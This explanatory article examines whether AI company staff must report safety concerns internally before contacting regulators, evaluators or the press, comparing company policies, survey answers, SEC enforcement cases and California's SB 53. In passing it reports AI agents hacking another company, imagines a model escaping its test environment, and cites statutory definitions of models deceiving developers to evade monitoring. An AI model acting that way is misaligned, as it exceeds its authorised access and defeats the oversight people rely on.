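# Must AI company staff report concerns internally before going outside?

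## What is the choice between internal-first and parallel reporting?

A concern policy is a company's written procedure for staff who believe that something at work is unlawful, unsafe or contrary to the company's promises. Many firms call it a whistleblowing or speak-up policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, says in *AI Companies* that the policy should state which concerns and people it covers, where reports go, how independent and competent the recipients are, how soon they answer, and what guarantee the reporter has against retaliation. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone for raising a concern.

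Much of a typical reporting policy describes the internal channel, which the company runs or pays someone to run, such as a compliance team, a hotline or a board committee. The policy must also specify whether staff have to use that channel before they contact anyone outside. An internal-first rule requires them to, while parallel reporting lets them report inside, outside or both, in any order and without telling the company.

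The order of reporting matters in AI development because much of the evidence about a model sits with the company that builds it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, expect employees and contractors to observe many risks from advanced AI before auditors, regulators and the public do. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined internal records of the episode. They could do so only because OpenAI gave them access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Without that access, only the company's staff would have known what the records contained.

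### Recipients and concerns

"Going outside" covers very different acts. Staff may report to a competent authority, a public body that the law empowers to receive and act on reports, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state attorney general. They may also go to a safety institute, a government body that may understand a model far better than an attorney general's office does but usually has no enforcement power. They may approach an outside evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests models or inspects safety work with the company's permission, which the company can withdraw. Or they may disclose their concerns to a journalist or directly to the public, which they cannot undo.

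Reports vary in subject as much as in recipient. The simplest case legally is a report of a breach of law, such as fraud or a false statement to a regulator. A report may also concern a breach of the company's own safety framework, its published commitments on how it will test for and limit severe risks. Companies recognise this kind of concern. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees report concerns about the framework itself through the firm's existing channels, anonymously if they wish. A statute can make such a breach unlawful by requiring developers to follow their published commitments.

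Dangers that break no rule are the hardest concerns to classify. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who had foreseen, before the attack on Hugging Face, that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment. That employee would have had a serious warning to give but possibly no violation to report.

A policy can set a different rule for each combination of concern and recipient. In its current policy, OpenAI (2026) lets staff approach a public authority without notifying the company, but lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It also asks contractors to go to their own employer first when the matter isn't an emergency and doesn't involve OpenAI employees. Whether a company has an internal-first rule therefore depends on who is reporting, what they are reporting, and to whom.

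### From exhaustion to free choice

For any one pairing, the possible rules run from strict to loose roughly as follows.

1. Exhaustion requirement: staff must take every internal step and wait for the result of each before they go outside.
2. Notice: staff must tell the company before they report outside, but they need not wait for an answer.
3. Encouragement: the company asks staff to start inside and leaves them free to do otherwise.
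4. Free choice: the company describes the internal and external routes and states no preference.

The first two are internal-first rules, since the company always hears a concern first. The last two are parallel reporting, and they formally permit the same conduct. They may still feel different to an employee, because the employer expressing the preference also decides on pay and promotion.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scholar's softer version of exhaustion, in which employees report internally first but can reasonably go outside once the internal process proves unresponsive. The effect of this model depends largely on what counts as unresponsive, and a fixed deadline is the obvious way to define that.

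An internal-first rule would redirect only people who would otherwise have reported outside first. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that the first report went to someone inside the organisation in 15 cases and to someone outside in the other 15. They drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, and none came from the recent AI industry, so the proportion may not carry over. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report on its whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisations. On either figure, many people start inside with or without a rule. An exhaustion requirement affects more people than other internal-first rules, because it also holds back those who have already reported inside, are dissatisfied with the reply and want to go outside before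 the last internal appeal is over.

### Pressure that works like a rule

A policy may allow an employee to report outside the company while other agreements with that employee penalise it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described one such arrangement in remarks quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically threatened staff with the loss of their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they were dismissed for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton concluded that an employee who realised the company had broken one of its commitments had "no one to turn to but the company itself". This is in effect harsher than requiring employees to exhaust internal channels first, because that requirement eventually ends.

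Fear of dismissal can discourage staff from reporting even when no contract term does. Beri and Baker found signs that fear of retaliation had weighed against reporting in over 40% of their cases, and between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote that colleagues would now expect to be dismissed for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes her post and the company's denial that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns.

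A written internal-first rule directs staff to report to a particular place, but this kind of pressure can make them too afraid to report anywhere. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than outright dismissal. A company therefore has to look at its contracts and its record, as well as its policy, to know what rule its staff actually face.

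### How the question arose in 2024

At AI companies, the debate began with departing employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced his resignation on the web forum LessWrong in April 2024. In May, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he confirmed there that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. By refusing, he gave up equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

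On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in Vox, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting the agreement existed was a violation, and anyone who declined to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders had not heard of the terms, which, by AIWI's account, OpenAI had apparently used since 2017 and more than 500 people may have signed.

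OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision allowing it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post. Documents then leaked to Vox cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because according to Gizmodo, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. On 23 May, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the agreement was mutual, and promised to drop the language from future exit papers.

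These accounts of the agreement don't cover the order in which people should report concerns. The agreement bound people who had already left, for whom a manager or a compliance team was of little use, and it threatened to penalize them for speaking to the public. Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, it seems to have deterred people from speaking.

### The Right to Warn letter

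On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They considered ordinary whistleblower law little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

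The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that bars criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism by interfering with equity or other benefits that staff have earned.
2. A verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can take a concern to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
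4. No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they say, staff should remain free to go to the public.

The process that the signatories want staff to use first leads to regulators and an independent body as well as to the board, so it is not an internal-first rule with an exception. William Saunders, one of the signatories, describes a model process in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In it, the company delivers an anonymous concern simultaneously to every board member, to a relevant regulator and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who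 can tell who is calling. An excellent internal hotline would not by itself meet the letter's condition. The letter does accept that confidential reporting should come before public disclosure.

The weak point is the word "adequate". The letter names the recipients that an adequate process must reach, but it doesn't say who decides whether a real process meets the standard. In his examples, Saunders approves of an employee who waits 30 days for a reply, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while keeping the confidential details to a minimum, but disapproves of one who ignores an existing process and posts a rant that gives away intellectual property. Most real disputes would probably fall in between, such as when the company replies on day 29 but says very little.

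In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April. The hotline was an internal channel, which was only part of what the letter had asked for. AIWI adds that in July, OpenAI whistleblowers reported the company's agreements to the SEC.

### An invented case

Suppose an engineer works for a developer whose published safety framework requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities before every major release. While reading evaluation logs for another purpose, she finds that nobody ran the test on the company's next model, which is due for release in ten days. About six colleagues have access to the same logs. She does not know whether a senior person approved the omission, another team ran a substitute test, or somebody forgot. The omission is confidential, and the logs that would prove it also contain details of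 the model's behaviour that could help someone misuse it.

Under an exhaustion requirement that gives the company 30 days to reply, the model could be in public use for almost three weeks before she may write to anyone outside. Under a notice rule, she could inform the company in the morning and an authority in the afternoon. The company would then know who had reported or, if it accepts anonymous notice, that the reporter was one of about seven people.

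Parallel reporting would let her write to the authority today without telling the company. Her identity might not stay hidden for long, though. Richter and Kusner point out that an investigation soon after a confidential report can reveal who made it if few people had access to the information. She could also ask the head of testing what happened. If another team did run the test, the answer might settle the matter within an hour. If somebody skipped it on purpose, her question may alert that person that she has noticed.

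## What do AI companies' policies tell staff to do?

The engineer in that example would probably start by looking up her employer's policy on raising concerns. Most AI companies don't publish their full policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and found public whistleblowing policies at two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed parts of their rules in codes of conduct, public statements or answers to the institute's surveys. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have disclosed little or nothing.

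Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it shows its whistleblowing policy to staff but does not publish it. If so, Meta's engineers know the rules, but regulators and job applicants do not. The institute warns that a private policy can hide restrictive terms. AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that four of six major companies still had not done so that December.

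### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy is dated 12 January 2026 and was still on the company's website in July. It "strongly" encourages staff to use internal channels, so that OpenAI can understand problems early, but does not require them to do so first. It tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority, that they need not notify the company in advance, and that OpenAI will protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so a reporter who turns out to be wrong can still have acted in good faith.

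OpenAI encourages internal discussion more strongly for safety concerns than for fraud or harassment. It asks staff to raise suspected misconduct when they notice it, but to raise a safety concern if discussion and collaboration are not dealing with it. OpenAI says safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate, so research and launch discussions are the best place for many of them. It tells staff who disagree with a decision to first ask whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong.

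Staff can take a safety concern to the compliance team or to the anonymous Integrity Line at any time, without first doing any of this. Still, several requests to talk things over with colleagues appear in the policy before the sentence about authorities.

All the authorities on OpenAI's list are governmental. The list includes the SEC, the federal agencies for employment discrimination and labour relations, and Congress as examples, along with any other agency or governmental body that enforces laws or is legally authorised to receive reports. OpenAI also points staff to the California attorney general's hotline, both for failures to comply with the state's frontier AI law and for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The second category covers someone who has seen a potentially catastrophic danger but cannot name a law that the company has broken.

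The policy also covers breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as its first example of a safety concern, but it classes an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The engineer's skipped test could therefore belong in either category, depending on whether somebody skipped it on purpose, which she doesn't know. The category affects how the company handles her report internally, but it should not affect her freedom to go to an authority, because OpenAI attaches that freedom to "concerns" without saying which kind.

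#### What changed after October 2024

In the version it published in October 2024, OpenAI said less about outside reports. It stated only that it "does not prohibit" staff from reporting to the SEC, the two employment agencies or any other agency that enforces laws. It did not mention advance notice, Congress or bodies that receive reports but do not enforce laws. It promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, but did not say whether that included concerns raised with an agency. The 2026 text covers each of these points.

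The older version also did not strongly encourage staff to raise concerns internally first. It told them to use whatever way was most comfortable. In the same passage, the revision made clearer both that staff had a right to go outside and that the company would prefer to hear first.

OpenAI's policy now also covers dangers that break no rule. In 2024 its safety example covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies, and OpenAI referred complaints about product launches or strategy to the teams in charge of them. The 2026 version has a separate category for safety concerns, which includes emerging risks from new capabilities and insufficient protection against known risks. An employee who expected a model to escape its test environment, but could not point to a violation, could now report the concern under that category.

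OpenAI's 2026 policy no longer explicitly bans attempts to identify anonymous reporters. The 2024 version prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. The 2026 version instead says that the company has no way to access identifying metadata and will respect a request for anonymity. These assurances cover the software and the people who handle the report, but they do not plainly forbid a manager from asking colleagues who made it.

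#### Leaks, and the exception for Europe

OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. It classes taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft, unless the law protects the act. In the same policy, OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct, so in effect it asks them to report a colleague they believe has talked to a journalist.

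In the statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure, and the company cites the technology's implications for US national security as a reason. The policy has no rule for researchers who criticise the company in public without revealing confidential information. They would have to judge the risk from other agreements or the company's past conduct.

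Staff in the European Union get a different answer about the press. An appendix to the OpenAI policy, which applies in member states with 50 or more employees, explains that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. They include these:

- The person has reported the concern internally, to a competent authority or to both, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limits.
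- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The person reasonably believes that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that somebody may conceal or destroy the evidence.

Staff can meet the first circumstance by reporting to an authority instead of internally, so it isn't quite an internal-first rule. An engineer in Ireland could therefore have a route to a newspaper that the policy doesn't describe for a colleague in San Francisco with the same logs.

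The main text protects "OpenAI Personnel", defined as employees, interns, agents, contractors and others who provide services to the company. That definition omits former employees, although the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was about them. The appendix also covers former employees and job applicants where EU law requires it.

#### Contractors

OpenAI asks contractors, in a footnote to its passage on misconduct, to take some matters to their own employer first. The employer will then let OpenAI know "as appropriate". A contractor's report may therefore reach OpenAI only if the employer, which wants to keep OpenAI as a customer, decides to pass it on.

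The footnote is the closest thing in the policy to an internal-first rule, but it is narrow. It covers which company to tell first, and contractors are still free to approach an authority. It is also attached to the passage about misconduct, so it is unclear whether a contractor who notices dangerous model behaviour, which OpenAI classes as a safety concern, has to follow it.

### Anthropic's policy

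Anthropic's published policy is narrower and deals with noncompliance with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When the first public version appeared in December 2025, AIWI called it partial because it left other misconduct and violations of law to unpublished policies. Those matters still fall under an internal whistleblowing policy that only Anthropic's staff can read. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that this policy covers potential violations of law, of company policies and of its own standards.

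Under the December version, as AIWI describes it, anonymous reports went through a tool from the outside company NAVEX to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Someone in the engineer's position, who cannot tell a breach from a misunderstanding, may find it much easier to ask an informal question than to make an accusation. This option also makes the internal route more convenient than any external one, so it may lead people to report internally first, though it doesn't require them to.

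Anthropic writes in its revised policy that it hopes staff considering an external report will "come to us first". The policy does not bar them from reporting potential violations of law to government authorities, but Anthropic asks anyone who reports outside to avoid unnecessary confidential detail. Like OpenAI, Anthropic encourages staff to report internally first, though its hope is milder than OpenAI's strong encouragement. The freedom to report outside is also narrower at Anthropic, where the wording covers potential violations of law, than at OpenAI, where it covers concerns in general.

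The request about confidential detail seems reasonable, given what evaluation logs can contain, but the reporter must guess how much an authority needs. If the engineer says only that nobody ran the test, the authority has little to check, but if she attaches the logs, she may later have to defend each page as necessary.

#### A breach of a voluntary promise

The tie to violations of law leaves a gap, because Anthropic's published reporting policy is about the RSP, which is voluntary. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, Anthropic says the RSP may go beyond the law or differ from it, and describes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that serves California's frontier AI law and other regulation.

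Suppose Anthropic skipped one of the regular briefings that it has promised the Long-Term Benefit Trust in its RSP since April 2026. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. An employee could report the omission internally as noncompliance. Under the published wording, she could also take it to an authority only if it might break a law, which would depend on the statutes. OpenAI's wording doesn't raise that question, at least where the authority is willing to hear the report.

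The framework also changes faster than the reporting policy. Anthropic aligned the reporting policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Most of the revisions since version 3.0 look small, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and the Future of Life Institute criticised it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. Once a company withdraws a commitment, an employee can no longer report a failure to keep it, even if she thinks the withdrawal itself is dangerous. At OpenAI she could report that worry as a safety concern. Anthropic's Transparency Hub offers a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, alongside an emergency alert system and the anonymous channel for RSP violations.

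All three of those channels are internal. Anthropic does not mention authorities in its July 2026 paragraph on whistleblowing, so an employee who read only the hub would not learn that the reporting policy leaves staff free to report to authorities.

### Safety institutes, evaluators and journalists

Both published policies are clearest about reporting to regulators and law enforcement, but the people best able to understand a concern about a skipped capability test may work at a safety institute or for an outside evaluator.

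Under OpenAI's wording, a safety institute without enforcement powers would count as an outside authority only if some law authorises it to receive reports. OpenAI introduces its list with "include", so it may intend a broader reading. An employee who relied on that reading would be taking a risk, because the same policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

The Future of Life Institute scored company policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, including protection for reporting AI risks to dedicated safety bodies and regulators. OpenAI received 0 for this and Anthropic 10. Anthropic's score is hard to reconcile with a sentence about government authorities and potential violations of law. Perhaps the institute counted safety institutes as government authorities, or gave weight to Anthropic's survey answers. An employee cannot know whether the company would also count safety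 institutes as government authorities.

AI companies invite outside evaluators to test their models. Anthropic names METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that have tested its models. Yet neither published policy names an evaluator as someone to whom staff may take a concern. AIWI reads the December 2025 text as allowing research partners and evaluation organisations to use Anthropic's internal channel. That would let an evaluator report a concern to the company, whereas the engineer needs to be able to take a concern to an evaluator.

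Under OpenAI's policy, giving the evaluator METR confidential material without permission would seem to count as unauthorised disclosure. But staff who work with an evaluator have permission to share some things, and the policy doesn't specify when a full answer to an evaluator's question becomes an unauthorised disclosure. This uncertainty became a practical worry for OpenAI's safety staff in October 2026, as Jasmine Wang's post about her dismissal showed.

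The Future of Life Institute assessed whether each company's policy protects responsible disclosure to the media, either after internal and regulatory channels have failed or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 and OpenAI 5. OpenAI's score probably reflects the European appendix to its policy, since the main text doesn't protect such disclosure.

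The engineer with the skipped test would therefore have different options at the two companies. At OpenAI, she could report noncompliance with the framework to the California attorney general without first telling anyone at the company. At Anthropic, she would first have to decide that the omission might be a violation of law. It is unclear whether either company's policy allows her to email a safety institute, and neither gives her permission to go to METR. If she worked for OpenAI in California and sent the logs to a reporter, the company would consider it misconduct.

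### What the other companies have told surveyors

Most of what outsiders know about the remaining companies comes from questionnaires that the Future of Life Institute sent out twice in 2025 and again in 2026. In the late 2025 edition, the institute asked whether a company's policy explicitly protects employees who disclose to external parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. The question covered cases where internal channels are unavailable, have a conflict of interest, or fail to resolve a serious concern in time. Companies could answer no, limited or full.

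"Full" meant protection under all of six conditions:

- an imminent risk of serious harm
- the involvement of management or the board
- a reasonable fear of retaliation
- missed deadlines in an internal investigation
- a report to a competent regulator, with no further condition
- a previous attempt to report internally

A company that ticked "full", the best available answer, thus claimed that staff could go to the regulator from the start. The question about journalists covered only cases where the internal route had failed or was unusable, so a "full" answer there did not claim that staff could go to the press while also reporting internally.

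OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered "full". OpenAI added a note that its policy protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws, which is much narrower than the answer it selected and excludes journalists. Even that note overstated the policy then in force, the 2024 version, in which OpenAI said only that it did not prohibit such reports. Asked who can receive reports under its policy, Anthropic selected a board member or board committee and a dedicated whistleblowing officer, but not an independent third party or a statutory authority. This doesn't contradict its answer of "full", because a company can protect outside reports without listing outsiders as a channel, but it does show that readers can learn little about a policy's wording from a ticked box.

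In response to another survey question, about contracts, OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempt internal reports and reports to regulators. It said it uses non-disparagement clauses only if they bind both sides.

#### Google DeepMind

Google told the surveyors that it has a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to its code of conduct and several internal documents. The Future of Life Institute did not accept the code as such a policy, though it noted that the code sets out reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In the survey, Google DeepMind listed an independent third party and a statutory authority among the possible recipients of reports. In the 2026 survey, it said that nothing had changed.

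The Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media and the same score for protecting reports to safety bodies and regulators. It cites the company survey as its source for Google's scores, so nobody outside Google can check the wording of the most generous press rule among these companies.

#### xAI

xAI changed its answer within months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it protected external disclosure in case of imminent risk of serious harm or a reasonable fear of physical harm. By late 2025 it claimed, under the "limited" option, to protect any report to a competent regulatory authority, with no condition attached. That would be a large improvement for staff with a concern about a broken commitment or a slowly growing danger.

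xAI's public statement is closer to the July answer. As the Future of Life Institute quotes it, employees have protections for raising concerns with government agencies "regarding imminent threats to public safety". xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the late 2025 answer is the most recent one. In neither of its 2025 answers did xAI claim to protect disclosures to journalists as such.

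#### Meta

In 2026, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol for reports of noncompliance with its safety framework and of specific dangers from catastrophic risks. Employees would report through internal channels, anonymously if they chose, and all reports would reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta did not mention authorities in its description of the protocol. The institute gave Meta's existing rules 8 out of 10 for informing staff about external channels and their right to use them independently of internal ones. It gave them 0 each for protecting disclosure to the media and exempting safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements.

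Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) records that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses at Meta illegal. In the 2026 index, the institute wrote that Meta's reasonable policy scores were "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Someone at Meta who read only the whistleblowing policy might therefore be too optimistic about speaking out.

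#### Microsoft and the rest

Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index. The Future of Life Institute cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics on it. The passage on employee concerns in Microsoft's safety framework directs staff to the company's existing channels but does not say whether they may go elsewhere first. A general company policy may well answer that, so the passage is weak evidence about Microsoft's rule.

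Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report relevant information to its compliance officer and promises no retaliation. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy, which it has not published, and an anonymous channel for users to report problems. The Future of Life Institute found nothing public on whistleblowing from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped its questions on the subject. The institute gives all four companies 0 for information about external reporting. It gives 0 wherever it has no information, so these scores do not mean that the companies forbid external reporting.

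### The rules side by side

No company that has published or described a rule on reporting to authorities requires employees to report internally first. In the table, "required first" means employees are protected only if they try the internal route first, unless an exception applies. "Silent" means the company has stated no rule for that recipient.

| Company and basis | Competent authority | Safety institute | Outside evaluator | Press or public |
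|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: published policy | Encouraged first; no notice needed | Unclear; free if a law authorises it to receive reports | Forbidden for confidential information without permission | Forbidden for confidential information; exceptions in the EU |
| Anthropic: published policy on RSP breaches | Encouraged first; freedom stated for potential violations of law | Unclear | Silent | Silent; the 2025 survey answer claims protection if internal channels fail |
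| Google DeepMind: survey answers | Free | Free, on the Future of Life Institute's scoring | Silent | Required first, with exceptions |
| Meta: survey answers and the Future of Life Institute's scoring | Probably free | Silent | Silent | Silent; Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI: late 2025 survey answers | Free | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alibaba Cloud: code of ethics | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
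| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai: no public policy | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

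## Can a company lawfully make staff report internally first?

A company usually can't lawfully make staff report internally first if the report concerns a breach of law and goes to a public authority. US securities rules protect direct reports to the SEC, and California law protects direct reports to many government bodies. In the EU and the UK, staff may go straight to the proper authority. New York is an exception, because employees are generally expected to tell their employer first under its whistleblower law. Companies have much more freedom to restrict contact with journalists and outside evaluators.

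The law can forbid an employer to write or enforce a rule that staff report internally first, and it can determine which employees may sue if the company dismisses them for reporting. An employee may therefore be free to contact an authority and still have no remedy if she loses her job for it.

### Reports to the SEC

The clearest American rule is Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. In FindLaw's copy of the rule, even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, unless the agreement covers a lawyer's work for a client.

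The rule doesn't mention internal reporting, but the SEC has enforced it against companies that insisted on being told first. The first case, in April 2015, concerned KBR, an engineering firm in Houston. According to the SEC's *Agency Announces First Whistleblower Protection Case Involving Restrictive Language* (2015), KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Settles With KBR On Effort To Impede Or Undermine Whistleblowers* points out that the SEC did not claim the statement had actually stopped anyone from contacting the agency. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to National Law Review. A company can therefore break the rule just by having the restriction in its documents.

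KBR replaced the statement with one that the SEC cited with approval. Under the new wording, reprinted in Covington's *SEC Order May Impact Employee Confidentiality Obligations* (2015), staff can report possible violations of federal law to a government agency without authorisation and without telling the company. OpenAI's current policy gives staff much the same assurances.

The SEC's approval of that wording did not by itself make a notice rule unlawful. In 2016, however, the agency brought a case against BlueLinx, a building products distributor. BlueLinx's severance agreements required departing staff to notify its legal department before disclosing company information to third parties, with no exception for the SEC. The agency objected that staff had to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. BlueLinx settled for $265,000.

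The closest case to a general internal-first rule involved the brokerage firm Guggenheim Securities. From 2016 to 2020, its compliance manual banned employees from contacting any regulator, on any subject, without prior approval from the legal or compliance department. The firm paid a $208,912 fine without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to National Law Review's *SEC Alleges Employer's Compliance Manual Violates Rule 21F-17*. JD Supra reports that the firm was fined even though its parent company had a separate policy telling staff they were free to report to the government. An AI company therefore can't rely on one permissive policy if a manual or training course contradicts it.

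Rule 21F-17 also applies to private companies, which many AI developers are. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements. Some lawyers doubt whether Congress gave the SEC power to regulate every "person", but National Law Review cites a federal decision in New York that rejected this objection.

The rule is less useful to AI safety staff because it covers only possible securities violations. Skipping a dangerous-capability test is not in itself a securities violation, but it might help prove one if the company had told investors that it ran such tests before every release. The engineer who found the skipped test may not know what the company told investors.

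#### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive any whistleblower award, and that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

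If the letter described the agreements accurately, their consent requirement closely resembled KBR's. It would have gone further than an internal-first rule, because the company could have refused consent. These remain allegations, and the SEC does not usually confirm whether it is investigating a company.

#### The cost of reporting only inside

An employee who reports only to her employer can lose legal protection. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior management about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not cover him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

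The Court also explained that a person who reports both to the SEC and internally is protected even if the employer retaliates only for the internal report. The safest course under the Act is therefore to write to the SEC first or at the same time. An internal-first rule would delay that protection. If the engineer did have a securities violation to report, and her company made her wait 30 days for an internal answer but dismissed her on day 12, she would not yet have reported to the SEC and, like Somers, would not be protected by the Act's anti-retaliation provision.

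The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, protects employees who report internally, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. It also gives them only 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, whereas the Dodd-Frank Act generally allows at least six years to sue and provides double back pay.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, deals specifically with AI staff. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

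SB 53's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a designer of the product's interface probably would not. The engineer was reading the evaluation logs for another purpose, so her status would depend on the rest of her job.

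A frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain information to any of these recipients, and may not retaliate against her for doing so:

- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of the Act's transparency chapter or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain harmful acts by a model without meaningful human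 oversight, or a model evading control.

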